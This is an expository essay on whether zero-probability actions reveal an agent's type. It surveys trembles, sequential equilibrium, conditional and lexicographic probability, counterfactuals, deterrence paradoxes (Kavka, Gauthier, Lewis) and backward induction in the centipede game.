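# Do actions of probability zero reveal what kind of agent one is dealing with?

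## What a zero-probability action is and why it might reveal an agent's type

In game theory, a zero-probability action is one to which a given model or agent assigns probability 0. Such actions get attention because people's behaviour often depends on something that never happens. For example, a shopkeeper gives correct change partly because of how customers would react if they caught a cheat, but if the shopkeeper never cheats, nobody sees that reaction. Game theorists, decision theorists and philosophers disagree about how much anyone can learn from this unperformed behaviour. Some treat it as a fact about the agent like any other, while others hold that nothing definite follows from supposing an action that was never going to occur.

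A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player at every possible ending. A strategy is a complete plan that specifies what a player does at every point where they might have to move, including points that the plan itself rules out. A set of strategies, one for each player, is an equilibrium if no player would gain by switching alone. The situations that arise when everyone follows the equilibrium make up the equilibrium path. All other situations are off the path and have probability 0 under the equilibrium.

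Players may also be unsure about another player's payoffs, beliefs, or decision rule. Whatever they are unsure about is called that player's type. They start with a prior probability for each type and update it by Bayes' rule as they watch what the player does.

The standard small example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Bonanno, in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives it these payoffs (the row player's first):

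| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gets one unit more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does (3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0). Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium of a single play, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 2 each.

### The argument from dispositions

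A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) explains that philosophers usually first analyze a disposition like fragility as a counterfactual, a statement about what would happen if something false were true. For the glass, the counterfactual is that it would break if someone dropped it. Philosophers have found many faults in this analysis, but even its critics accept that dispositions and counterfactuals are closely tied. The argument for taking unperformed actions seriously applies the same idea to agents.

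1. An agent's disposition is how it would act in each situation, including situations that never arise.
2. Other agents choose partly by what they expect it to do in those situations. They respond to the disposition as well as to the acts they see.
3. So a difference in unperformed behaviour alone can change what others do, and with it what everyone receives.
4. Therefore others should take account of what an unperformed action would show about the agent's type, and so should the agent itself when it chooses.

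Steps 2 and 3 are hard to deny. A small game in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (Milchtaich, 2023) illustrates them. Player 1 can stay out, for a payoff of α, or enter by one of two routes, L or R. If player 1 enters, player 2 learns this but not which route player 1 took, and picks l or r. Player 1 then gets 2 if player 2 picks l and 0 if player 2 picks r, whatever the route. Player 2 gets 1 for matching l to L or r to R, and 0 otherwise.

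When α is 1, player 1's best choice depends on how player 2 would explain her entry. If he would assume she had chosen R, he would pick r, and she should stay out. If he would assume L, he would pick l, and she should enter. So if she stays out, it is because of what he would believe after her entry, an event of probability 0, and Milchtaich considers the opposite belief about as reasonable. When α is above 2, staying out is best whatever player 2 would believe. Much of the dispute about zero-probability actions is over which of these two situations a given game resembles.

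Step 4 goes further than step 3, because it moves from the value of having a disposition to the rationality of acting on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes the two using Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone and leave a further thousand dollars in plain view. One can grant that a rational person would cultivate the disposition to take only the closed box before the prediction is made, and still hold that taking everything is the rational act afterward. So someone may accept that dispositions matter a great deal to other people and reject the last clause of step 4.

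### Three strengths of objection

The mildest version of the objection is about arithmetic. Probability theory defines the probability of a type given an action as P(type and action) divided by P(action). If the action has probability 0, so does the numerator, and 0/0 is undefined. Halpern (2018) notes in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* that this leaves it unclear how an agent should proceed after learning something she had given probability 0. He adds that this apparent technicality plays a critical role in the analysis of games with several moves.

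A tougher critic grants that one can always assign a number to the missing probability, but objects that one can assign too many. Quine asked whether Julius Caesar, had he been in charge during the Korean War, would have used the atom bomb or catapults. Either answer can sound right, depending on whether the speakers hold fixed his ruthlessness or his arsenal. Nelson Goodman found the same problem with a match that nobody strikes. To conclude that it would have lit if struck, one has to keep some actual facts (the match is dry, there is oxygen) and drop others (the match is unlit). A rule that keeps whichever facts would still have held if someone had struck the match is circular, because it relies on a counterfactual to define counterfactuals.

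The most radical critic considers it contradictory to suppose that an agent takes a zero-probability action. If the agent's description logically implies that it cooperates, then "this agent defects" describes no possible situation, and a probability conditional on it measures nothing.

### A ratio of errors that never occur

This example shows how the arithmetical complaint leads to the complaint about too many answers. An agent is either a reciprocator or an opportunist, with prior probability 1/2 each. Both types are certain to cooperate, the reciprocator because it prefers to and the opportunist because cheating at this stage would not benefit it. An observer nonetheless sees the agent defect and has to judge which type it is.

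Bayes' rule gives 0/0. Now let both types make mistakes. The reciprocator defects by error with probability e, and the opportunist with probability k times e. Then

P(opportunist | defection) = (½ · ke) / (½ · ke + ½ · e) = k / (1 + k).

The e cancels, so it makes no difference whether mistakes happen once in a hundred plays or once in a trillion. If k is 1, the probability that the agent is an opportunist is 1/2, and the defection is no evidence. The probability is 0.9 if k is 9 and 0.1 if k is 1/9.

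As e shrinks to 0, all these versions converge on the same description, in which both types cooperate with certainty and k does not appear. The ratio between the two error probabilities also doesn't have to stay constant as e shrinks. If the reciprocator errs with probability e and the opportunist with probability e², the opportunist's share of the errors goes to 0. If the probabilities are swapped, it goes to 1. The share can approach any value from 0 to 1, depending on how the two error probabilities shrink.

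The missing number k, a ratio between mistakes that nobody makes, can determine whether an opportunist cooperates. Suppose that after a defection the observer can keep dealing with the agent or leave. Staying is worth 1 to her if the agent is a reciprocator and −1 if he is an opportunist, and leaving is worth 0. She stays if k is below 1 and leaves if k is above 1. Now take an opportunist who would gain from one defection but would lose more if she left. If k is above 1, he cooperates, as the example assumed. If k is below 1, he defects, and the assumption that both types cooperate for certain fails.

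### Four ways to fill the gap

Game theorists and philosophers have four standard methods for drawing conclusions from a zero-probability action. All four avoid dividing 0 by 0, but supplying k is a harder test.

The best-known method is the one just used, the tremble, which gives every action a small probability of being taken by mistake. Selten (1974), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, a working paper published as a journal article in 1975, used trembles to sort good equilibria from bad. One adds trembles to the game, finds the equilibria of the perturbed game, and keeps the limits of those equilibria as the probabilities of mistakes go to zero. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, made beliefs part of the solution. A sequential equilibrium consists of a strategy for every player and a belief about the history of play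 at every point where someone might have to move. Each decision must be optimal for the rest of the game given those beliefs, both on and off the equilibrium path. The beliefs must also be consistent, meaning that they are the limit of beliefs that Bayes' rule yields when every action has positive probability.

In the example of the two types, consistency allows any k. Milchtaich remarks that off-path beliefs in such solutions "may be largely arbitrary" and proposes the stricter requirement that a player's planned action be optimal under every consistent belief, not just one. Some games have no equilibrium that meets this requirement. His game with the two routes has none when α is above 2, even though player 1's best move there is obvious.

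Another weakness of consistency is that consistent beliefs may not fit any alternative set of strategies that the players might have been following. Kreps and Ramey (1987) showed this in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, correcting an earlier claim by Kreps and Wilson. Milchtaich explains that a player in a sequential equilibrium plans on the assumption that no one will depart from the strategies again, but the player's beliefs about the past may be incompatible with that assumption.

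A different approach gives up the definition of conditional probability as a ratio and takes conditional probabilities as basic. Halpern traces it to Karl Popper and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s, and the main axioms to Alfréd Rényi. There are three: an event has probability 1 given itself; probabilities given the same event add up in the ordinary way; and for V inside X inside U,

P(V | U) = P(V | X) · P(X | U).

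Conditioning on a tautology recovers the ordinary probabilities, as *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability* (2016) notes. In *Multistage Games with Communication*, Myerson (1986) used a system of this sort to require that no player could expect to gain by manipulation "even after zero-probability events".

We can apply the last axiom to the two types by taking U to be everything that might happen, X a defection, and V a defection by the opportunist. The left side is 0 and so is P(X | U), which leaves 0 = P(V | X) · 0. Every value of P(V | X) satisfies this equation. The axioms guarantee that a coherent answer exists but do not determine which one.

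Extra principles, such as independence between players, can sometimes narrow the choice. Battigalli (1996) discusses a game in which one player's strategy has prior probability 0 and the observer learns only about the other player's choice. If the players choose independently, the observer has learned nothing about the first player, so the conditional probability of that strategy must stay at 0. Independence does not help with the reciprocator and the opportunist, because there the question is what an agent's action shows about that same agent.

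Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements*, gave each player a ranked list of probability distributions. The first is the player's primary theory of how the others will act, the next is a secondary theory, and so on. In the example, the observer's primary theory is that the agent is equally likely to be either type and that both types cooperate. Her secondary theory covers defections and attributes them to the opportunist with probability k/(1 + k). We should expect k to reappear here, since Blume and colleagues prove that in finite games ranked lists and sequences of trembles are interchangeable.

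Their approach does differ from sequential equilibrium in when a player uses her secondary theory, and this difference matters to the whole dispute. In a sequential equilibrium, a player turns to a secondary theory only when events have refuted the primary one, whereas a player with lexicographic beliefs always uses it to break ties. In one of their games, the row player is indifferent between two actions if the column player does what she expects, but prefers one of them if he does something to which she gives primary probability 0. She chooses the one she prefers in that case, so her choice is determined by an action that she does not expect and that does not occur.

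Blume and colleagues also show what is needed to determine the probability that a defector is of a given type. One refinement, Myerson's proper equilibrium, requires each player to regard another player's worse action as infinitely less likely than a better one. If we treat the reciprocator's and the opportunist's behaviour as two parts of a single player's plan, this rule implies that the defector is almost certainly the type that loses less by defecting, presumably the opportunist. This inference requires measuring the two types' losses on a common scale, and the rule is a substantive claim about how agents make mistakes. Forward induction, which interprets an unexpected move as deliberate, is also a substantive claim about why such moves occur.

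The remaining method comes from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. On their theory, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true if, of the possible worlds where A holds, C holds in those most similar to the actual world. (Stalnaker assumed that there is always a single closest world; Lewis allowed ties.) Formally, a selection function takes the actual state and a supposition and returns the closest states in which the supposition is true. Bonanno stresses that the theory by itself does not constrain which states count as most similar. He illustrates this with a comic strip in which a father asks his son whether he would jump off a bridge if all his friends did. The boy says he probably would, because either all his friends, some of them level-headed and afraid of heights, went mad at the same moment, or the bridge is on fire.

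The boy picked a closest world by asking what would best explain the strange behaviour, while his father held the bridge fixed. Bonanno shows that the same choice comes up in the simplest games. Suppose a player chooses A because she believes it is the best reply to what her opponent is doing. In the closest world where she plays B instead, either she has the same belief about her opponent and is acting irrationally, or she is still rational and her belief is different. Similarity alone does not determine whether her belief or her rationality changes.

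### What to expect and what would happen

The closest-world rule also differs from the other three methods because it concerns what would have happened if an action had taken place. Trembles, basic conditional probabilities and ranked theories concern what to believe on learning that the action did take place. In a stock example, it is certain that if Oswald did not kill Kennedy, someone else did, because somebody shot him. But it is probably false that if Oswald had not killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

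The two main theories of rational choice differ in the same way. Evidential decision theory judges an act by what one should expect on learning that it was done, weighting each outcome by its probability conditional on the act. Those conditional probabilities are normally undefined for an act of probability 0, so the act has no value until they are defined some other way.

Causal decision theory judges an act by what it would cause. The version Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978 weights each outcome by the probability that it would occur if the agent performed the act.

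The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference between evidence and causation with a coin of unknown bias. Heads on one toss is evidence of heads on the next but doesn't cause it. Unlike a causal theorist, an evidential theorist counts connections of that kind in favour of an act. When an act has probability zero, the evidential theorist lacks a probability conditional on it. They may take one from the limit as small probabilities of error, called trembles, shrink to zero, as Wolfgang Spohn does in his equilibrium concept for players who resemble each other. The causal theorist doesn't divide by the probability of the act, so 0/0 never arises, but they have to say which facts to hold fixed.

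### Whose zero it is

Much confusion comes from not specifying whose probability is 0. If an observer assigns an action probability 0, the agent may still be able to take it, and if the agent does, the observer needs some belief about the agent. This can happen without a mistake. Milchtaich points out that in games with a continuum of moves, play can reach a zero-probability situation without anyone deviating, since a player who draws a number at random between 0 and 1 always draws one that had probability 0. What type of agent took the action is then an ordinary question, and the only difficulty is that the model lacks the information to answer it.

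The probability of zero can instead be the agent's own. Bonanno notes that models of games usually assume a player is never uncertain of her own choice, so she gives probability 0 to every alternative, even though she could still perform any of them. He distinguishes what an agent considers possible, given her beliefs, from what is causally possible, and causal decision theorists insist that deliberation concerns what is causally possible. Here the agent, rather than an observer, wants the answer, because she is comparing the act she has settled on with the others. Some philosophers deny that she should have any probabilities for her own acts while she is deciding.

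Within a single game, an observer and an agent can disagree about whether one of the agent's actions has probability zero. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, discuss a solution concept in which each player allows for infinitesimally likely mistakes by everyone else but none by herself. They find some of the resulting play odd, because a player may pass up the chance to secure her best payoff now and rely on making no mistakes later, even though mistakes are not completely impossible.

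Other actions have probability zero because they are logically impossible. A program that returns "cooperate" on every input cannot return "defect", and a perfect predictor, by definition, cannot have made a false forecast. Allowing for errors doesn't help, because a program that sometimes returned "defect" would be a different program. Halpern's axioms for basic conditional probability don't allow conditioning on the empty event, and a ranked list of theories gives no answer when every theory on it assigns the supposition probability 0.

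If no world contains the defection, the closest-world rule makes every claim about what would be true if it occurred vacuously true. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles*, defends this orthodox view, on which all counterfactuals with impossible antecedents are true (or at least not false). He attributes the impression that some are false to a fallible rule of thumb that people use to assess counterfactuals. His opponents, whose case *Williamson on Counterpossibles* takes up, hold that some are plainly false. If Williamson is right, "if this program defected, it would be an opportunist" and "if this program defected, it would be a reciprocator" are both true, so neither helps someone decide how to treat the program. His opponents can allow that one of the two is false, but they then have to say which impossible situation is closest to the actual one, which is Goodman's problem again with even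 less to hold fixed.

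## Threats that work and are never carried out

Threats are the easiest case to start with, because the unperformed action is usually one the agent could take, such as starting a price war or firing missiles. But if a threat succeeds completely, the agent never acts on it, so the threat works only through an action of probability zero.

### The entry game

One firm, the incumbent, has a market to itself. Another firm, the entrant, decides whether to enter. If it enters, the incumbent either fights a price war or shares the market. The game happens once, and both firms know the payoffs (the entrant's first):

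| | Incumbent plans to fight | Incumbent plans to share |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Enter** | −1, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the entrant enters and the incumbent plans to share, neither firm can gain by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for the entrant to stay out while the incumbent plans to fight. Entering would give the entrant −1 instead of 0, and the incumbent already has 2, the most it can get. Staying out is still a best choice if the incumbent would fight only with some probability p, as long as p is at least 1/2, because entering is worth 1 − 2p on average.

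The threat can be part of this equilibrium because planning to fight doesn't lower the incumbent's expected payoff. If the entrant enters with probability q, planning to fight instead of share lowers that payoff by q, the chance of entry times the 1 unit the incumbent gives up by fighting. When q is 0, the loss is also 0, and the definition of an equilibrium doesn't restrict what the incumbent plans. But the equilibrium depends on the plan to fight, even though the price war has probability zero. If the incumbent planned to share instead, the entrant would do better to enter, and the incumbent would end up with 1 instead of 2.

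### Would fighting be worth it if the moment came?

Selten proposed a test for such threats in 1965, about a decade before his work on trembles. A subgame is the rest of a game from a point where the player to move knows everything that has happened so far. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, the players' strategies form an equilibrium in every subgame, including those that are never reached when the players follow these strategies.

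After entry, only the incumbent's decision remains. Sharing gives it 1 and fighting gives it 0, so the plan to fight fails the test. An entrant who works this out expects 1 from entering and 0 from staying out, so it enters. Solving a game this way, from its last move to its first, is called backward induction.

The unknown ratio k from the example of the reciprocator and the opportunist doesn't matter here, because an incumbent who sees an entry has no hidden type to infer. Sharing is better than fighting by 1, whatever the reason for the entry. Trembles lead to the same conclusion, because if entry happens by mistake with any positive probability q, planning to fight lowers the incumbent's expected payoff by q.

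But the test does hold the incumbent's payoffs and rationality fixed while supposing the entry. Suppose some incumbents enjoy price wars and get 2 from fighting. For an incumbent of that type, fighting passes the test, and an entrant who gives the type a probability of at least 1/2 has no reason to enter. So subgame perfection rules out only those threats that conflict with what the entrant knows about the incumbent. (An incumbent that faces many entrants in turn may also fight to build a reputation, which is a different game.)

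### Intending to do what would be wrong

Nuclear deterrence has the same structure as the threat of a price war, but carrying out the threat would be far worse. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate. Bluffing is too risky because its rival would probably find out through leaks or espionage. A real intention would very likely prevent the attack. But if the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people, and the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

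Kavka concludes that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. This conflicts with a principle most people take for granted, that intending a wrong act is itself wrong. If a murder plan fails only because the victim dies of a heart attack first, the person who planned it seems as bad as a murderer. Kavka replies that intentions usually matter because of the acts they lead to, but a deterrent intention also has effects of its own on other people. If it works, it prevents the situation in which it would be carried out. A person can therefore want to have the intention without wanting to retaliate.

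Kavka's argument allows a small risk that deterrence fails. If the intention to retaliate reduced the probability of attack to exactly zero, his case for forming it would be stronger, because there would be no risk of a massacre to weigh against the benefit.

Kavka's next paradox is that a rational and morally good leader could not form the intention to retaliate. On his account, a person rationally intends an act only if her view of the reasons for it produces or justifies her disposition to do it, and this leader sees conclusive reasons against retaliating. She can grit her teeth and pledge to retaliate, but Kavka says this is only trying to form the intention. To succeed, she would have to change her values, perhaps through re-education, until she preferred revenge to the lives of innocent people. Kavka's third paradox is that it could be morally right for her to corrupt herself in this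 way.

### Does a rational policy make the act rational?

The same problem arises for an agent that cares only about its own results. Suppose an attack would lower a nation's payoff by 100, retaliating would lower it by another 10, and a real intention to retaliate would cut the probability of attack from 20% to 1%. Without the intention, the nation's expected payoff is −20. With it, the expected payoff is 0.01 × (−110) = −1.1, so forming the intention is the better choice. But after an attack, the nation gets −110 if it retaliates and −100 if it holds back.

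David Gauthier argued in 1984 that retaliating would be rational here, because adopting the policy was rational. He later set out his reasoning in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). An agent whose threat has failed considers whether making it was right given what the agent knew at the time, and if so, carries it out. This reasoning lets people make commitments they couldn't make if they only ever considered what would be best from now on.

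David Lewis, who also developed the closest-world theory of counterfactuals, agreed with Gauthier about the policy but not about the act. *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (Lewis 1984) answers the charge that it is inconsistent to accept a policy and reject the actions it requires: "To form an intention today is one thing. To retaliate tomorrow is something else." In the example, forming the intention is right because −1.1 is better than −20, but retaliating is wrong because −110 is worse than −100. Lewis finds it sad that doing the right thing first might cause the wrong thing later.

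Lewis also offers Gauthier a better argument than the one Gauthier gave. Implanting an intention in oneself seems to require implanting a desire that would move one to act on it. Retaliation would then satisfy a desire the agent has, so it sounds rational after all. Lewis replies that it would be rational only in a minimal sense, because the new desire would clash with everything else the agent wants.

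### The toxin puzzle

Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) leaves out war and morality to isolate the question of whether someone can form such an intention. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you do intend to drink it, you will be paid before the afternoon, and you may then change your mind and keep the money.

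Tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. If you know this and expect to be rational, you expect not to drink, so it is hard to see how you could intend to, however much you want the money.

The toxin puzzle is a harsher test of intention than deterrence is, because a successful deterrer never has to face the choice. In the entry game, the incumbent's choice has probability zero because the entrant decides to stay out. In the toxin puzzle, the time for drinking will certainly come, and the agent is the one who gives drinking probability zero.

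The answer also matters in the philosophy of action. Mele notes in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* that if someone could form the intention to drink and then act on it with no reason to drink, not every intentional act would be done for a reason.

### Gauthier changes his mind

By 1994 Gauthier accepted that a rational agent cannot intend what she believes she will have no reason to do, and he had changed his account of what counts as a reason. He now held that an agent may carry out a commitment somewhat to her own disadvantage if she still does better than she would have done without making any commitment. By this standard one should drink the toxin, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither.

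Most threats fail the same standard. In Gauthier's example, two neighbours share the upkeep of a lane. One threatens to let it decay if the other stops helping, although she would rather maintain it alone than lose it. If the other stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves her worse off than if she had never made it. The incumbent in the entry game is in the same position, since it gets 0 by fighting and would have got 1 by sharing without any threat. So it isn't rational to carry out these threats, and a rational agent who knows this can't sincerely make them.

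In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, MacIntosh describes Gauthier's later theory as allowing assurances but not threats. That is right for single threats, but Gauthier makes an exception for general policies. Suppose an incumbent faces ten entrants in separate markets, and its policy of fighting keeps out nine. If it fights the tenth, its total payoff is 18, compared with 10 if it had shared every market from the start, so fighting is rational on Gauthier's revised account. Lewis's reply to the earlier theory still seems to apply, though, because sharing the tenth market would bring the total to 19.

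The exception doesn't cover nuclear retaliation of the kind Kavka describes. Gauthier says that no rational agent can sincerely make an "apocalyptic threat", one that, if carried out, would harm the agent more than the whole policy could ever benefit them. He admits that, on this view, someone might need such a threat to avoid a disaster and be unable to make it.

### What the other side should conclude

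A potential attacker needs to know the probability that the defender would retaliate. If the attacker knows the defender's payoffs and assumes the defender will be rational after the attack, the attacker can use subgame perfection to predict the response. The unperformed retaliation is then only a prediction, and the attacker should discount it when retaliating would be pointless. Announcing the threat gives the attacker no further information, because a bluffing defender would announce it too.

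Kavka and Lewis both treat a genuine intention as a present fact about the defender. Kavka's nation worries that spies will discover a bluff, which assumes there is something for them to discover. Lewis considers the officers in missile fields and submarines who have formed an intention to retaliate uselessly. They formed it to protect their country, but having it makes them vengeful, whether or not anyone ever attacks. A potential attacker with good evidence of this intention should take the threat seriously.

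The same evidence would show that the officers don't fit the assumptions behind the attacker's forecast. On Kavka's account, they couldn't be both fully rational and morally good. Kroon sets out a stronger view in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, that a rational agent cannot have senseless revenge as an end. Of these positions, only Gauthier's 1984 theory would allow an attacker to expect useless retaliation from a defender simply because the defender was rational.

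Lewis's position seems stronger to me. An attacker can reasonably fear a vengeful defender even if the defender would have no good reason to retaliate. But a disposition can be useful without the agent having it, so the attacker needs evidence of something that exists now and would produce the retaliation, such as hatred, a standing order or an automatic launch system.

Theories of deterrence have often skipped this step. In *Double Deterrence*, Zagare (2023) criticizes classical deterrence theory for treating the same players as rational when others deter them and irrational when they deter others. He quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who wrote in 1959 that the enemy must expect "us to be vindictive and irrational if he attacks us". A theory could consistently assume a rational attacker and a vengeful defender, but in mutual deterrence each country has both roles. The theory then has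 to explain why the same leaders would calculate carefully before an attack and stop doing so after one.

Lewis doubted that real nuclear deterrence involved the paradox. After an attack, a commander wouldn't know how much of the country was left or whether a counterattack could still save some of it. Lewis thought the intention to strike back only when it might do some good was frightening enough to deter an attack. If he was right, an attacker who dismissed retaliation as pointless would misjudge the choice the commander would face.

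### Beliefs that nobody tests

An attacker can also be wrong about the defender and never find out. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993), Drew Fudenberg and David Levine defined an equilibrium in which players correctly predict the moves others actually make but may be wrong about what others would do in situations that never arise.

In the entry game, suppose the incumbent would share, but the entrant believes it would fight with probability 0.9. The entrant then expects a payoff of −0.8 from entering, so it stays out. It sees nothing that contradicts its belief, and the incumbent keeps its payoff of 2 even though it would not have fought. An observer would see the same outcome in the equilibrium where the incumbent does plan to fight, so the lack of entry is no evidence of which kind of incumbent it is.

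A stricter version requires players to be right about any situation that other players' deviations could cause. This would correct some false beliefs, since people occasionally meet opponents who behave strangely. It doesn't help this entrant, who can learn how the incumbent responds only by entering.

The entrant could test the threat by entering once, although no country can run such a test with nuclear weapons. If the incumbent always responds in the same way, the test has a 0.1 chance of revealing that entry is safe, which would be worth 1 on each later occasion. The test has an expected loss of 0.8, so it is worthwhile only if the entrant expects more than eight later chances to enter.

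Lewis's view of American war plans fits this pattern. The plans included "massive attack options", which he hoped and believed nobody intended to carry out. He thought the plans helped to deter the Soviet Union anyway, because nothing in them showed that no one would follow them. If he was right about American intentions, any Soviet leader who expected an all-out salvo was mistaken, and decades without a nuclear attack gave that leader no reason to think otherwise.

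## The centipede game and the move that rational players never make

In the entry game, the incumbent could choose its best reply to entry without forming any opinion of the entrant, because the entrant had no further moves. Backward induction is less secure when a player who makes an unexpected move will move again, because the unexpected move may be evidence of what that player will do next. The standard example is the centipede game, which the economist Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981.

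A four-move version appears in Engineering & Science's *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), an article in the magazine of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). Rita and Bruce have two pots of money in front of them, one with 40 cents and the other with 10. They take turns, and Rita goes first. Whoever's turn it is can take the larger pot, which ends the game and leaves the smaller pot to the other player, or pass, which doubles both pots. If nobody has taken after four turns, Rita gets the larger pot. (The original version had 100 turns, hence the name.)

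| | Rita gets | Bruce gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Rita takes on turn 1** | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| **Bruce takes on turn 2** | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| **Rita takes on turn 3** | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| **Bruce takes on turn 4** | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| **Nobody takes** | $6.40 | $1.60 |

On turn 4, Bruce gets $3.20 by taking and $1.60 by passing, so he takes. On turn 3, Rita can foresee this, so she takes $1.60 because passing would leave her with 80 cents. On turn 2, Bruce can foresee that, so he takes 80 cents because passing would get him only 40. Rita therefore takes on turn 1. She gets 40 cents and Bruce gets 10, although each would have received sixteen times as much if both had always passed.

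A little doubt would change Rita's mind. If she passes on turn 1 and Bruce takes, she loses 20 cents. If he passes too, she can take $1.60 on turn 3 and gain $1.20. So passing is worthwhile if she thinks there is more than a 1/7 chance that Bruce will pass. The same threshold applies to Bruce on turn 2, since the pots double at every pass.

### What Bruce would think after a pass

Bruce takes on turn 2 because he expects Rita to take on turn 3, and he expects that because he considers her rational and thinks she considers him rational. But he only gets to turn 2 if Rita has passed, and by the same argument a rational Rita would not pass. So the argument assumes that Bruce still trusts Rita's reasoning just after she has made a move that a rational player would not make.

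In lecture slides on a three-move game, Pacuit and Roy ask what Bob should think of Ann if he ever has to move. Either she doesn't hold the beliefs about him that the argument requires, or she made a mistake. Either way, their rationality is not common knowledge, which would mean that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

Ken Binmore raised this objection in 1987, claiming that rational players would not necessarily return to their backward-induction strategies after a departure from the backward-induction path. Years later, he believed that most theorists had come to accept this. Philip Reny applied the argument to Rita's own choice. As *Checkmate* (Levitt, List and Sadoff, 2009) summarizes his point, the players may start with a common belief that everyone maximizes expected payoff, but they can no longer hold it if Rita passes on turn 1. Bruce then need not follow backward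 induction, so passing can be rational for Rita.

Suppose that if Rita passes, Bruce will think she is confused and may well pass again. He then passes too if he puts the chance of her passing again above 1/7. A rational Rita who expects this should pass on turn 1 and take on turn 3. But if a rational Rita would pass, then a pass does not show that she is confused. Bruce's inference therefore undermines itself, and backward induction does not determine what he should infer instead.

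Asheim (2022), in *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox*, studies a procedure that deletes strategies in rounds, based on common belief that players are rational and cautious. If each player moves only once, only the backward-induction strategies survive, provided the game has no relevant ties (a player never chooses between two moves that could give that player equal payoffs). If players move more than once, other outcomes may survive too. In the game with Rita and Bruce, both taking and passing on turn 1 survive for Rita. If a third person chose on turn 3, and Bruce's beliefs about that person and Rita were independent, Bruce would learn nothing about the third person from Rita's pass and would have no reason to pass.

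### Knowing that Rita will take

Aumann (1995) formally defended backward induction in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*, proving that if the players' rationality is common knowledge in a game where everyone sees all earlier moves, play reaches the backward-induction outcome. Aumann assumed that the game has a unique subgame perfect equilibrium, but *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) notes that excluding relevant ties is enough.

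*On the Centipede Game* (Aumann, 1998) uses an even weaker assumption, requiring only that, at the start, the players commonly know that they will choose rationally on the turns they actually reach. A short argument for the four-move game shows why this is enough.

1. Suppose play could reach turn 4 in some scenario compatible with this common knowledge. Bruce would take there, because he is rational on turns he reaches.
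2. In that scenario, Rita passed on turn 3 knowing that Bruce would take on turn 4. She gave up 80 cents for nothing, which was irrational on a turn she did reach. So play cannot reach turn 4.
3. If play could reach turn 3, Rita would have to take there, since turn 4 is out of reach. Bruce would then have passed on turn 2 knowing this, which was irrational. So play cannot reach turn 3 either.
4. By the same reasoning, Rita cannot have passed on turn 1.

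This argument doesn't depend on what Bruce would think after a pass that doesn't happen. It avoids Reny's conclusion because it assumes knowledge, and nobody can know something false. In the case where Rita rationally passes, both players may be rational and certain of it at the start, but Bruce is also wrongly certain that she will take, an error that Aumann's assumption excludes.

So Binmore and Aumann can both be right about the centipede game, because Binmore's claim is about what rational players might do after one of them leaves the path, and Aumann's theorem is that they never leave it. The theorem's weakness is its assumption, which requires Bruce to have an infallible opinion about a choice Rita hasn't made yet. If Rita doesn't make that assumption, she can't conclude from the theorem that she should take the 40 cents.

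### Two theorems with opposite conclusions

Robert Stalnaker, who helped develop the closest-world theory of counterfactuals, went further and denied Aumann's general theorem that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies the backward-induction solution. A player is substantively rational if, for every point in the game, the player would choose rationally if play reached that point. Aumann had proved the implication and Stalnaker proved that it fails, though they appeared to be using the same definitions. Halpern holds in *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* that both proofs are correct.

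The disagreement doesn't affect the outcome of the centipede game, given Aumann's result of 1998, but it does affect other games with the same sequence of turns. Suppose Rita and Bruce now always receive equal amounts, and each can stop the game or pass:

| | Each player gets |
|---|---|
| **Rita stops on turn 1** | 2 |
| **Bruce stops on turn 2** | 1 |
| **Rita stops on turn 3** | 0 |
| **Nobody stops** | 3 |

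Backward induction leads to passing on every turn. Rita would pass on turn 3 to get 3 instead of 0, so Bruce should pass on turn 2, and Rita should pass on turn 1. But suppose Rita stops on turn 1, Bruce would stop on turn 2, and Rita would pass on turn 3. Suppose also that both players know all of this about each other.

Rita's choices are rational. Stopping on turn 1 gives her 2, whereas passing would give her 1 because Bruce would stop. On turn 3, passing would give her 3 and stopping would give her 0. Whether Bruce's plan is rational depends on what he would believe if Rita passed on turn 1, which he knows she won't do.

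On Aumann's reading, we judge Bruce's plan by what he actually knows. He knows that Rita would pass on turn 3, so stopping for 1 would give up 2. His plan is therefore irrational, so the situation is not a counterexample to the theorem.

Stalnaker allows Bruce to change his mind about Rita. She knows that Bruce would stop, so passing on turn 1 would be foolish. If she passed anyway, he could reasonably conclude that she chooses badly and would do so again on turn 3 by stopping. He would then expect 0 from passing and 1 from stopping, so his plan to stop is rational. Every choice is rational at the point where the player would make it, and both players know this, yet the game ends at once with 2 each instead of 3.

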